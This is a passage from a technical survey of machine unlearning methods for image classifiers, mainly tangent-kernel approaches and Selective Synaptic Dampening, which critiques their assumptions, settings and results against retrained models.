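Accuracy on the forgotten class was 0.2% or less in all four networks. On the retained images, the transformers matched or exceeded the retrained models, while the convolutional networks lost some accuracy. The largest gap was 5.8 points, for MobileNetV2 with 200 images per class. On a harder collection of drawings and other renditions, ViT-Base classified 23% of unseen images correctly after unlearning, compared with 30% for the retrained model.

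Fine-tuning with random labels also reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, and those models took about as long to relearn it. Fast-NTK's advantage is therefore its higher accuracy on the retained classes. For MobileNetV2, accuracy on those classes was only 66.94% after fine-tuning with random labels.

Using so few weights also undermines the derivation of the shift, which assumes that the model can fit every training example exactly. ResNet-110 has about 9,000 adjustable weights here, but fitting ten outputs for each of the 4,500 retained images imposes 45,000 conditions. The kernel matrix therefore has no inverse without damping. The accuracies in the table confirm that the convolutional networks did not fit their training data.

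In another experiment, the method may have forgotten too much. Li and colleagues froze the networks and trained a new final layer on both the retained and the forgotten classes. With 20 classes and 50 images each, ViT-Small scored 79.5% on the forgotten class with the original pretrained weights, 33.3% with random weights and 0% after Fast-NTK. They interpret the 0% as successful removal, but a score below that of a random network could equally be a sign of damage. The comparison lacks a model retrained without the class, which would start from the same pretrained weights and probably still have features that help recognise it.

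### Using a kernel to choose new labels

Fast-NTK uses the kernel to calculate the new weights directly. *MUSO* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses similar kernel algebra to calculate new labels for the forget set, and then fine-tunes the model on all the data with gradient descent.

For a linear model with more weights than examples, they prove that suitable labels make fine-tuning end exactly at the retrained weights. The proof assumes that training reaches the fitting solution closest to its starting point. The right labels are the retrained model's own predictions, which can be calculated without retraining. Let w₀ be the starting weights, w the trained weights and Π the projection onto the retained gradients. The retrained weights are

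w′ = w₀ + Π(w − w₀)

In the earlier example with three weights, training went from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 2, 0). The projection keeps only the first coordinate, which gives the same weights as retraining, (1, 0, 0). These predict 1 for the forgotten example, so its new label is 1 instead of 3. Fine-tuning with that label also ends at (1, 0, 0). This step is unnecessary in a linear model, since the formula already gives the weights, but a non-linear network can also be trained on the new labels.

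Yang and colleagues confirmed the theory on 600 handwritten digits with 5,000 random features. When the model had to forget a whole class, their labels reduced the average squared distance from the retrained weights from 0.1027 to 0.0001. Random labels increased it slightly, to 0.1037, even though the resulting accuracy on the forgotten class was close to the retrained model's.

For deep networks, the method treats the final layer as the linear model and the earlier layers as fixed features, and recalculates the labels as those features change. It needs the final layer's original starting weights and a sample of the retained data, usually 20%. The condition for exact unlearning no longer holds, because ResNet-18 has only 512 final features for CIFAR's 50,000 training images. If the retained images span all 512 dimensions, Π changes nothing and the final-layer formula returns the original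 model's predictions as labels. The linear theory therefore doesn't explain the results on networks.

Those results depended on which data the model had to forget. After forgetting the sea subclass, the model scored 55.88% under a membership inference attack, close to the retrained model's 59.08%, while four rival methods scored below 8%. After forgetting a random 1% of CIFAR-100, it scored 19.72%, compared with 55.44% for the retrained model.

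*On Unlearning for Time-Series Forecasting* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that predict future measurements from past ones. Each reading appears in many training examples, and all of them have to go into the forget set when that reading is deleted. If each example contains 96 past values and 24 future ones, one reading appears in 120 examples.

The method fits a kernel predictor to the retained data and uses its predictions as new labels for the affected examples. It approximates the kernel to save memory and averages the predictor over several random initial networks. A small diffusion model, which learns to generate values by removing noise, then corrects the difference between the kernel's predictions and the real network's. It learns this correction from the full training data, on the assumption that the errors will follow the same pattern after deletion.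 The method then performs the unlearning by fine-tuning on the corrected labels.

The table shows the error relative to a retrained model's forecasts on the forgotten inputs.

| Dataset | No unlearning | Kernel labels only | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 6.56% | 5.24% | 4.63% |
| Traffic | 15.57% | 11.38% | 9.93% |
| Brain signals | 5.24% | 4.27% | 3.75% |
| Body movement | 11.96% | 9.84% | 9.77% |

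The kernel labels account for most of the improvement, from about two thirds on brain signals to nearly all on body movement. The full method took between a fifth and a half of the time needed for retraining. Much of the original gap remains, though some of it may be ordinary variation between retrained models.

### Predicting what later training will undo

A model that has successfully forgotten information may recover it during further training. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, study this in knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent entities such as people and places as vectors and use them to score possible facts. Their method removes a fact by moving the vectors of the entities involved. Other true facts about those entities then fit less well, so further training on them pushes the vectors back and restores the forgotten fact.

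The method uses the tangent kernel to predict this reversal. Let Φ contain the score gradients of the facts used in later training, K their kernel ΦΦᵀ, and r the amount by which forgetting has worsened each fact's score. The predicted change of the vectors is

Δ = −Φᵀ(K + σI)⁻¹r

where σ reflects the length of the later training. The forgetting loss counts a fact as forgotten only if its score is poor both before and after this change. The kernel anticipates the reversal, and gradient descent on that loss performs the unlearning.

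In a simplified linear version, a fraction σ/(λ + σ) of an edit survives later training in a direction where ΦᵀΦ has eigenvalue λ. If σ is 1, 10% survives where λ is 9 and about 91% where λ is 0.1. The method therefore favours directions that later training barely changes. The calculation takes little compute because each fact's score depends on only three vectors. It assumes that the gradients stay fixed during later training. The owner does not yet have the new facts, so it also assumes that the artificial examples used in their place resemble them.

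Fazel and colleagues measure leakage as how much more the ranking of forgotten facts rises after further training than it does in a retrained model given the same training. They compare against a retrained model because it can also infer some deleted facts from the rest of the graph. On facts from the Freebase database, leakage was 0.022 for their method, 0.044 for the better of two rivals and 0.074 for the other, which uses Fisher information. Adding a tangent-kernel projection to the better rival lowered its leakage only from 0.047 to 0.046 in a separate set of runs. The leakage of 0.022 still amounts to 37.5% of the knowledge that retraining would have removed.

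Further deletion requests can also interfere with earlier ones. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, report two failures after a series of requests: later data becomes harder to forget, and data forgotten earlier comes back. They analyse a linear model that takes one gradient step per request to raise the loss on the forget set and lower it on the retain set. If w is the vector of weights, each step has the form

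w → (I + M_f − λM_r)w − c

M_f and M_r are the curvatures of the two losses multiplied by the learning rate, λ is the weight on the retain loss, and c depends on the labels. If several requests share a direction in which M_f exceeds λM_r by at least 0.1, each request multiplies any component of the weights in that direction by at least 1.1. The total factor is at least about 2.6 after ten requests and 117 after fifty. The model can stay usable only if the terms in c cancel this growth. Shi and colleagues argue that this cancellation either blocks new forgetting or reverses old forgetting.

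The theorem establishes only the growth, and it requires the forget set's curvature to dominate. If the forget and retain sets come from the same distribution, their average curvatures are similar and the condition fails once λ reaches 1. The analysis explains a possible failure but is not an unlearning method. It also does not cover the mixed-linear method, which moves towards a minimum of the retain loss at every request and still matched retraining closely after ten requests.

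## Selective Synaptic Dampening: shrinking the weights the forgotten data uses most

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) uses the diagonal Fisher to find weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole, and shrinks those weights towards zero. It does not try to calculate the weights that retraining would produce. Foster and colleagues, who presented the method at AAAI in 2024, build on evidence that large networks memorise individual training examples and that weights in later layers specialise in particular features. Shrinking only the specialised weights should therefore remove what the network memorised and leave its general knowledge intact. In their example, the network should no longer recognise Jane Smith but may still recognise that a picture shows a person.

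### The algorithm

SSD has two settings, a threshold α and a dampening constant λ, and works in four steps:

1. After training, compute the diagonal Fisher over all the training data and store it, one score per weight.
2. When a request arrives, compute the same scores over the forget set.
3. For each weight, divide the forget-set score by the stored score to get a ratio r.
4. If r is greater than α, multiply the weight by λ/r, or by 1 if λ/r is greater than 1. Leave all other weights alone.

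With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight with a ratio of 12 keeps 1/12 of its value, or about 8%, while a weight with a ratio of 9.9 does not change.

Foster and colleagues present the sliding factor λ/r as an improvement on pruning, which would set every selected weight to zero however far it was above the threshold. But every selected weight has a ratio above α, so it keeps less than λ/α of its value. If λ is at most 1 and α is at least 10, every selected weight loses at least 90%. The result therefore depends mostly on which weights pass the threshold, and λ only affects how much of the remaining 10% is kept. The cap at 1 has no effect unless λ is larger than α.

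A later search by Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), reported in *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening*, supports this. They varied both settings while removing the rocket class from CIFAR-100. α determined the results and λ hardly mattered, except that accuracy fell sharply when λ was exactly 0. They suggest this happens because weights set to zero act like dead neurons. That is hard to reconcile with the original face experiments, in which selected weights kept less than 0.2% of their value and accuracy on the other faces barely changed.

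Implementations should follow the equation in the original paper, not the pseudocode, which contains an error that the follow-up paper repeats. The pseudocode takes the smaller of the dampened weight and the original weight, so negative weights would never change. For example, a weight of −2 that should shrink to −0.17 would stay at −2, because −2 is the smaller number.

Selective Synaptic Dampening shrinks weights without estimating their retrained values. In the earlier example of fitting one value to 1, 2, 3 and 10, the trained value is 4 and the squared gradients are 9, 4, 1 and 36. Their average is 12.5, so the ratio for the 10 is 36/12.5 = 2.88. With a threshold of 2 and λ = 1, the value would shrink from 4 to 1.39, fairly close to the retrained value of 2. Adding 100 to all four numbers leaves the ratio at 2.88, but the value now falls from 104 to 36, while retraining gives 102. Zero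 is a more sensible target in a network, where it switches a connection off, but the method still doesn't aim for the retrained weights.

### Why stored scores can replace the retain set

Foster and colleagues compare the forget set's scores with scores for all the training data, which an owner can compute once before discarding the data. The retain set would be the more natural comparison, but it changes with every request, so its scores would need a new pass over the data each time. In their timing test, having the full-data scores in advance saved 84% of the method's computing time. They argue that the full-data and retain-set scores are nearly identical because the forget set is usually a tiny part of the training data.

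This is true for most weights but not for the specialised ones the method looks for. If the forget set is a share s of the training data, the score for all the data is s times the forget-set score plus (1 − s) times the retain-set score. The forget set therefore raises the full-data score it is compared with, and the ratio of the forget-set score to the full-data score can never exceed 1/s, even for a weight the retain set does not use.

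| Forget set | Share of training data | Forget-to-retain ratio needed to pass α = 10 | Largest possible r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 CIFAR-10 images | 0.2% | 10.2 | 500 |
| One CIFAR-100 class | 1% | 11 | 100 |
| One CIFAR-20 class | 5% | 19 | 20 |
| One CIFAR-10 class | 10% | No weight can pass | 10 |

For forget sets of up to 1%, the substitution has little effect. At 5%, a weight has to be almost twice as specialised to pass the same threshold, and at 10%, a threshold of 10 should select no weights. The original experiments only tested forget sets of up to 5%.

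*UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) retested SSD with ResNet-18 over a grid of settings. It measured the gap to a retrained model as the sum of the accuracy differences on the retained classes and on the forgotten class. When one CIFAR-10 class was removed, the best threshold was 8, with a gap of 0.29 points. At a threshold of 10, the gap was at least 91 points, almost the same as with no unlearning. For CIFAR-20, thresholds up to 15 worked but 20 did not. Both results fit the limits in the table.

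They also used their best settings for one class to remove two classes in a single request, which halves the largest possible ratio.

| Dataset | α | Largest possible r, one class | Gap | Largest possible r, two classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 10 | 0.00 | 5 | 94.80 |
| CIFAR-20 | 15 | 20 | 0.43 | 10 | 86.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 100 | 0.72 | 50 | 46.24 |

SSD failed on the first two datasets, as expected from the arithmetic. On CIFAR-100 it forgot part of the two classes, although no ratio should have exceeded the threshold of 50. This probably happened because of how the software computes the scores.

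### Batch size as a hidden setting

*On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published SSD code averages the gradients in a batch and then squares the result, instead of squaring each example's gradient first. As a result, gradients that point in opposite directions cancel.

Suppose two forgotten examples both have a gradient of 3 for some weight, while two retained examples have gradients of 3 and −3. Every squared gradient is 9, so the correct ratio of the forget set's score to the full data's score is 1. If all four examples share a batch, their average gradient is 1.5, which gives a score of 2.25. The forget set alone has an average of 3 and a score of 9. The ratio is then 4, although it should never exceed 2 because the forget set is half the data.

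Cancellation tends to be stronger in the full training data, which mixes many classes, than in a forget set drawn from one class. Larger batches allow more cancellation, which raises the ratios, so the same α selects more weights. In the grid by Muizz and colleagues, removing a CIFAR-100 class with α = 10 left a gap of 5.9 points with batches of 64 images, 24.3 points with 256 and 54.2 points with 512. A published value of α is therefore of little use without the batch size.

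Random shuffling also changes which examples share a batch, so the results can vary between runs on the same trained model. Foster and colleagues described the method as deterministic and reported no variation for class and subclass requests. Lanyon and colleagues corrected the code but kept α at 10, and noted that the corrected version needs its own tuning.

### What a request still needs

Once an owner has stored the scores, each request needs only the trained model and the forget set with its labels. *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024) removed the need for labels by replacing the Fisher score with the gradient of the size of the network's output, which measures sensitivity without a loss function.

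The forget set has to be reasonably complete. When Muizz and colleagues tried to remove a whole CIFAR-10 class using only five of its images, the gap was 89.9 points, compared with 0.29 using all 5,000. Some networks collapsed and others kept the class almost intact. Choosing the best α between 5 and 50 for the smaller sample reduced the gap only to 87.5 points. A score from five images is a noisy estimate, and dividing it by the stored score can make a weight look specialised by chance. This is a problem for an owner who wants to remove a class but has already deleted most of its images, which is a different task from forgetting five particular images.

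### How the original settings were found

Foster and colleagues ran 50 trials of an automated search, with α between 0.1 and 100 and λ between 0.1 and 5. They searched on only two classes, rockets and the second of CIFAR-20's two vehicle classes, and then used these settings:

| Network and task | α | λ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, all CIFAR tasks | 10 | 1 |
| ResNet-18, faces | 50 | 0.1 |
| Vision transformer, whole class | 5 | 1 |
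| Vision transformer, subclass | 25 | 1 |

The paper attributes the higher threshold for faces to the similarity between classes. The classes in the face dataset are 105 celebrities, whose faces have much more in common than objects such as a rocket and a mushroom.

Both classes used to search for settings also appear in the main results, so the method is partly tested on the data used to tune it. Results on other classes better show how well the settings carry over.

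### Results against retraining

The table compares SSD with a model retrained without the forget set. Each cell gives the retrained model's result first and SSD's second. The last column gives the share of forgotten images that a membership inference attack labelled as training data.

| Request | Network | Accuracy on retained data | Accuracy on forget set | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, rocket class | ResNet-18 | 72.83% / 74.54% | 0% / 0% | 1.04% / 2.20% |
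| CIFAR-100, rocket class | Transformer | 90.07% / 88.90% | 0% / 0% | 3.23% / 1.80% |
| One face | ResNet-18 | 100.00% / 98.42% | 0% / 0% | 0.00% / 1.11% |
| CIFAR-20, rocket subclass | ResNet-18 | 81.54% / 82.43% | 10.74% / 2.17% | 3.85% / 10.80% |
| CIFAR-20, sea subclass | ResNet-18 | 81.30% / 81.72% | 91.47% / 75.35% | 52.09% / 21.80% |
| CIFAR-20, sea subclass | Transformer | 94.55% / 95.57% | 95.12% / 97.05% | 65.96% / 82.20% |
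| CIFAR-20, baby subclass | ResNet-18 | 81.45% / 79.25% | 80.03% / 8.85% | 44.82% / 1.40% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 random images | ResNet-18 | 91.45% / 88.68% | 94.10% / 93.61% | 74.22% / 72.65% |

SSD did best at forgetting whole classes. On the rocket class, it changed 1.7% of the weights and removed the class completely, and its accuracy on the retained data stayed within two points of the retrained model's. The run took 120 seconds, including about 110 to load the model and compute the metrics, while retraining took half an hour. SSD was also much faster and more accurate than Fisher forgetting.

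Subclasses were harder. On the sea pictures with ResNet-18, SSD forgot too much. The attack flagged 21.80% of them, far below the retrained model's 52.09%, which creates a risk of the Streisand effect. Two rival methods that teach the network wrong or random answers scored even lower, at 0% and 4.45%. Five epochs of fine-tuning on the retain set came closer to the retrained model, at 62.82%, but lowered accuracy on the retained data by about nine points. With a vision transformer and α = 25, SSD forgot too little on the same pictures.

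SSD fails more clearly on the baby subclass, which appears only in the paper's appendix. A retrained ResNet-18 still recognises 80% of the baby pictures because it has learned from other pictures of people. After SSD, the network recognises fewer than 9%.

The selection rule helps to explain these errors. The Fisher ratio measures how heavily the forget set uses a weight, but not whether the remaining data would have taught the network the same thing. The tangent-kernel shift accounts for this because it depends on the error that a retrained model would make on the forget set. SSD has no such term, and it uses the same threshold α for rockets, which a retrained model mostly fails to recognise, and for babies, which it mostly still recognises. The rule can still work when the threshold suits the case. On the baby subclass, the vision transformer's attack score after SSD was 77.20%, almost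 the same as the retrained model's 77.37%.

The match on random images is weak evidence because the original model's attack score of 75.78% was already as close to the retrained model's 74.22% as SSD's 72.65%. SSD also lowered accuracy on the retained data by two points. On the vision transformer, SSD moved the attack score from 90.76% to 85.54%, away from the retrained model's 91.77%.

### Are settings within one order of magnitude manageable?

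Foster and colleagues acknowledge that finding suitable settings is a practical limitation. They respond that across two very different networks, α stayed between 5 and 50 and λ between 0.1 and 1, one order of magnitude each. A user would therefore have a fairly small range to search.

The range of λ matters little because λ barely affects the outcome. The wide range of α is a concern because small changes within it can decide whether the network remains usable. When SSD removed the baby class from CIFAR-100 with α = 10, ResNet-18's accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.38% to 44.05%. With α = 20, it fell only to 72.98%, and the class was still completely forgotten. Schoepf and colleagues later showed that the usable values also depend on the class and the type of request.

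Muizz and colleagues reproduced the failure on the baby class and found that it depended on the batch size. With α = 10, accuracy on the other classes fell from 72.8% with batches of 64 to 6.1% with batches of 256 and 2.0% with batches of 512.

Their results also include the best evidence for SSD. They tuned it on five CIFAR-100 classes other than babies and lamps, and chose α = 50, λ = 0.5 and a batch size of 64. Without further tuning, these settings removed both babies and lamps and came within about half a point of retraining. So with ResNet-18, the same settings can work for many whole classes of one dataset.

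The settings carried over less well between datasets. The values that worked best on CIFAR-20 and CIFAR-100 left a gap of 31 points on CIFAR-10, and those chosen on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-20 left a gap of 32 points on CIFAR-100. Part of the reason is that the largest possible ratio differs between datasets. The best thresholds for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-20 and CIFAR-100 were 8, 15 and 50, which are 80%, 75% and 50% of that maximum. A threshold set as a share of the maximum might transfer better, although the three best settings also used different batch sizes.

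On a vision transformer, no setting in their grid worked for all five CIFAR-10 classes they tested. The best setting left the model with 43% accuracy on one class it was supposed to forget. For another class, the same setting reduced accuracy on the retained data to 9.6%, which is worse than guessing among the nine remaining classes.

The best values for other kinds of model can fall outside this range. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) tuned SSD to remove hazardous knowledge from a language model. The best settings were a threshold of 0.5 and a dampening constant of 0.001 for biology, and 1.0 and 0.01 for cybersecurity. With the biology settings, SSD selects even weights that matter only half as much to the forget set as to the comparison data, and removes more than 99% of their value.

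The argument holds best for an owner who removes whole classes and can test several thresholds. The owner knows that accuracy on the forgotten class should be zero, and can look for the threshold that achieves this with the least damage to the other classes. For a subclass or a random set, the target accuracy is unknown without retraining, so the owner has no way to choose between even a few candidate thresholds.

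### Repeated requests and the lack of a guarantee

SSD has no repair step, so Foster and colleagues expect accuracy on the retained data to decline after enough requests. They also expect the stored scores to stay usable for many requests, because each request changes few weights. But shrinking one weight in a network changes the gradients of others, so the stored scores can become wrong even for weights that the method never touched. Foster and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they argue that outdated scores would only cause the method to protect some weights it has already shrunk.

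Muizz and colleagues found that forgetting failed before accuracy declined. They requested the removal of five classes, one after another, and recomputed the scores before each request. Accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 classes stayed at about 95%, but average accuracy on the classes that should have been forgotten was 47.7% after two requests, 63.3% after three and 76.1% after five. These averages would result if the network forgot the first class and kept about 95% accuracy on every later one. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-20, but on CIFAR-100 the forgotten classes stayed forgotten.

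The limit on the ratio may explain the difference. If the recomputed scores exclude classes that have already been forgotten, each remaining CIFAR-10 class makes up a larger share of the data. The largest possible ratio then falls from 10 to 9 at the second request and to 8 at the third, which equals the threshold. On CIFAR-100, it falls only from 100 to 96 over five requests and stays far above the threshold of 50.

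A longer series of requests did cause the decline that the original paper predicted. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, removed nine CIFAR-10 classes one at a time from a small convolutional network. SSD's accuracy on the remaining classes was 86.4% after the first request, 70.8% after the second and 56.0% after the ninth, when only one class was left and a retrained network scored 100%. Accuracy on the classes it was meant to forget rose from zero to 54.3%. Hatami and colleagues multiplied selected weights by 1/(1 + λr) instead of λ/r, but this change is unlikely to have caused the decline, because at their threshold of 25 it keeps 3.8% of a weight instead of 4%.

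Foster and colleagues acknowledge that SSD gives no mathematical guarantee that the information is gone, even after a single successful request. Accuracy cannot confirm the removal either when the request covers a whole class. Muizz and colleagues compared SSD with a trivial edit that blocks the forgotten class at the output layer and changes nothing else in the network. This edit came slightly closer to retraining than SSD did on all three CIFAR datasets.

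Relearning speed gave a clearer sign that information remained. The unlearned vision transformers were fine-tuned for five steps, each using five images of the forgotten class mixed with retained images. Accuracy on the forgotten class rose to 33.6% after SSD, while the retrained model was still at zero.

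## Attempts to set the dampening threshold automatically

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks every weight whose importance ratio exceeds the threshold α, and later papers often reuse published values of α. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026), which tests the removal of single records, keeps α = 10 and λ = 1. *From Membership-Privacy Leakage to Quantum Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives 0.1 to 100 as the typical range for α, which is the full range Foster and colleagues searched. Hsu and colleagues used α = 10 for CIFAR-10 and α = 100 for their dataset of 1,000 images.

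The same threshold can also mean different things in two papers. The forget sets in that small dataset made up 10% or 20% of the training data. If the forget set's scores are divided by the scores for all the data, as in the original method, the ratio cannot exceed 10 or 5 respectively, so a threshold of 100 would select nothing. The formula in Hsu and colleagues' paper divides by the retain set's scores instead, and that ratio has no upper limit.

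Since 2024, several papers have proposed rules that choose α automatically. Each rule replaces the manually chosen threshold with an assumption about the forget set or a target for the model's accuracy on it.

### How wide is the usable range?

Schoepf and colleagues found that α worked from about 10 to 80 when rockets were one of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, but only from about 5 to 25 when the same images were a subclass within a CIFAR-20 class of vehicles. Rockets are 1% of the training data in both tasks, so the largest possible ratio is 100 in both. The range is probably narrower in the second task because fewer weights matter only for rockets when other vehicles share their label. The usable range also varies between classes in the same dataset. An α of 10 suited other CIFAR-100 classes but was too low for the class "baby".

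If the threshold is below the range, SSD also shrinks weights that the retained classes need, and accuracy on those classes falls. The membership inference attack still mostly fails, but only because the network has lost most of what it learned. If the threshold is above the range, SSD changes few weights or none, so accuracy on the retained data stays high but the attack succeeds again on the forgotten images. Choosing the threshold by the attack alone would therefore set it too low, and choosing it by retained accuracy alone would set it too high.

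### Choosing a percentile instead of a threshold

Adaptive SSD, the method that Schoepf and colleagues propose, fixes the share of weights to shrink and reads α off the distribution of ratios. It rests on three assumptions:

1. λ can stay at 1, because it has little effect on the results.
2. The sizes of classes, and of groups of similar examples within them, follow a power law, with a few large groups and many small ones.
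3. Similar examples share some of the weights that memorise them, so forgetting twice as much data takes less than twice as many weights.

If s is the forget set's share of the training data, the method shrinks the top q per cent of weights, where

q = log(1 + 100s)

and α is the percentile of the ratios at 100 − q. The formula does not specify the base of the logarithm, and the base changes the size of every edit.

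| Forget set | Share of data | Weights selected, natural log | Base 10 | Base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 CIFAR-10 images | 0.2% | 0.18% | 0.08% | 0.26% |
| One CIFAR-100 class | 1% | 0.69% | 0.30% | 1.00% |
| One CIFAR-20 class | 5% | 1.79% | 0.78% | 2.58% |
| One CIFAR-10 class | 10% | 2.40% | 1.04% | 3.46% |

With natural logarithms, the rule changes 0.69% of the weights to remove the rocket class from CIFAR-100, or about 76,000 of ResNet-18's 11 million. The hand-tuned method changed 1.7%. Both removed the class completely, but accuracy on the retained data was slightly higher with the rule (75.12% against 74.54%), which is consistent with its changing fewer weights.

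The assumptions support a curve that flattens as the forget set grows, but not specifically a logarithm. A square root would flatten too, and Schoepf and colleagues don't derive the logarithm from a power law. For small forget sets the curve is almost straight, so the third assumption hardly matters there. For a given share of data to forget, the rule also selects the same percentage of weights whatever the size of the network. A request to forget 1% of the training data changes about 31 weights in a network of 4,500 and about 590,000 in a vision transformer of 85 million, even if both must forget the same number of examples.

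The paper's formula for α also inverts the ratio. SSD selects a weight when its forget-set score divided by its full-data score exceeds α, but the formula takes the percentile of the full-data score divided by the forget-set score. Suppose ten weights have forget-to-full ratios of 0.01, 0.02, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, and the rule should select the top 10%. Any α between 4 and 20 selects only the last weight. The inverted ratios run from 0.05 to 100, and their top tenth starts somewhere between 50 and 100, which is too high a threshold to select any weights. The published results would be hard to obtain with the inverted ratio, so the code probably uses the correct one.

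A percentile has two advantages over a fixed α. When the forget set is 10% of the data, no weight can pass a threshold of 10, but the percentile rule still selects 2.40% of the weights. The percentile rule is also less sensitive to batch size, because it depends only on how the ratios rank, and multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the ranking. But the averaging error that Lanyon and colleagues found in the published code distorts some weights' ratios more than others, so batch size can still affect the ranking.

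### Does the rule match retraining?

Schoepf and colleagues repeated the original SSD benchmarks with the adaptive rule. The table shows cases where the two methods differed, with accuracy on the retained data first and on the forget set second.

| Request | Network | Retrained | SSD, hand-set α | Adaptive SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby, CIFAR-100 class | ResNet-18 | 73.10% / 0% | 44.05% / 0% | 76.10% / 0% |
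| Lamp, CIFAR-100 class | Transformer | 90.10% / 0% | 89.06% / 36.89% | 88.64% / 0% |
| Electrical devices, CIFAR-20 class | Transformer | 94.71% / 0% | 95.82% / 53.53% | 95.40% / 0% |
| Natural scenes, CIFAR-20 class | ResNet-18 | 81.33% / 0% | 82.33% / 0% | 79.32% / 0% |
| Baby, CIFAR-20 subclass | Transformer | 94.50% / 93.23% | 95.54% / 94.10% | 94.21% / 40.71% |
| Sea, CIFAR-20 subclass | ResNet-18 | 81.30% / 91.47% | 81.72% / 75.35% | 80.60% / 34.20% |
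| Sea, CIFAR-20 subclass | Transformer | 94.55% / 95.12% | 95.57% / 97.05% | 94.89% / 84.81% |
| 100 random images, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 91.45% / 94.10% | 88.68% / 93.61% | 90.67% / 95.30% |

The rule works well for removing whole classes. It removed every class from both networks, including the three that hand-set thresholds had failed to remove, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the retained data.

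Adaptive SSD forgets too much when the forget set is a subclass. Schoepf and colleagues tested five subclasses on two networks, and in all ten cases adaptive SSD left accuracy on the forget set below the retrained model's. The hand-set threshold came closer to retraining in six cases, the adaptive rule in one, and they tied in three. For the sea subclass, a retrained ResNet-18 still classifies 91% of the images correctly and the adaptive version only 34%, though Schoepf and colleagues describe this result as stronger unlearning.

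This happens because every subclass has 500 images, or 1% of the data, so the rule selects 0.69% of the weights each time. That is the right order of magnitude for rockets, which a retrained model mostly fails to recognise, but too much for sea pictures, which it mostly still recognises. The size of the forget set doesn't indicate how much the network could have learned about the forgotten images from the remaining ones.

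When the forget set consisted of randomly chosen images, adaptive SSD left accuracy on it at 95.30%, the same as the original model's. This result matches retraining well because the original model needed almost no change.

### Removing wrong labels

Schoepf and colleagues also tried the rule on data-entry errors. They trained small fully connected networks on an e-commerce company's records to predict whether an order would arrive early, on time or late. They mislabelled between 0.25% and 10% of the training orders, then used adaptive SSD to forget those orders, and repeated this for 100 random sets of errors. They tested the networks on the most recent 20% of orders. The table shows test accuracy for the largest network (five layers of 250 neurons) and the share of weights the formula selects when it uses natural logarithms.

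| Wrong labels | Weights selected | Original | Retrained | Fine-tuned | Adaptive SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.22% | 85.95% | 86.19% | 85.94% | 85.98% |
| 1% | 0.69% | 86.00% | 86.77% | 86.21% | 86.61% |
| 2.5% | 1.25% | 86.18% | 86.48% | 86.11% | 87.10% |
| 5% | 1.79% | 86.39% | 86.64% | 86.34% | 86.86% |
| 7.5% | 2.14% | 86.51% | 86.85% | 86.60% | 85.36% |
| 10% | 2.40% | 86.56% | 86.73% | 86.54% | 82.53% |

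With up to 5% wrong labels, adaptive SSD improved the network slightly and usually did better than fine-tuning on the correct records. Fine-tuning was a weak baseline, however, because it ran for only one extra epoch at a low learning rate. With 10% wrong labels, accuracy fell four points below the original network's, although the rule selected only a third more weights than at 5%. Accuracy did not fall this way in the networks with two layers of 50 neurons and three of 100. The formula has no term for the network, so it could not adjust for this difference.

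The experiment with wrong labels is also a strange test of error removal, because the errors did little harm. The original network's accuracy rose as the share of wrong labels increased. With 2.5% and 5% wrong labels, the network treated with adaptive SSD outperformed the one retrained without the errors. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that training on some errors makes a network more robust. That result is useful to an owner who only wants better predictions, but it is not evidence that the network behaves as if it had never trained on the errors.

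### Unlearning without labels

The label-free variant in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* changes the importance score and leaves α to the user. Foster and colleagues replace the diagonal Fisher with the average size of the gradient of the squared output norm:

Ωᵢ = average over examples of |∂‖f(x)‖² / ∂wᵢ|

Here f(x) is the list of the network's outputs for one example, and ‖f(x)‖² is the sum of their squares. Using the norm takes one backward pass, whereas measuring the sensitivity of each output separately would take one per output. The selection rule and the dampening factor stay the same.

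Thresholds do not carry over directly from the Fisher version, because the Fisher score squares each gradient and the label-free score does not. If the gradients for the forget set were four times as large as for the full data, the Fisher ratio would be 16 and the label-free ratio 4. The norm of the outputs can also change without any change in the predictions. Adding 10 to every output before the softmax leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the squared norm of the outputs (2, 0) from 4 to 244.

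Foster and colleagues searched α between 1 and 50 and chose one value for each type of task: 10 for CIFAR-100 classes and for subclasses, 5 for CIFAR-20 classes and 3.5 for random images. They also measured how α affected ResNet-18 when they removed the rocket class.

| α | Attack | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on retained data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.6% | 0% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 74.7% |
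| 10 | 0% | 0% | 75.7% |
| 25 | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| 50 | 29.4% | 71.9% | 76.3% |

Any value from 5 to 25 worked. At 1 the network was ruined, and at 50 it still recognised most rockets.

Muizz and colleagues tuned both versions on whole classes with ResNet-18, and the label-free version came slightly closer to retraining on all three CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, its gap was 0.11 points, compared with 0.29 for the Fisher version. It had the same trouble with subclasses. After forgetting the sea subclass, ResNet-18 recognised only 18.06% of the sea pictures. The label-free version therefore still requires knowing how much a retrained model would recognise.

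### Searching until the forget set is misclassified

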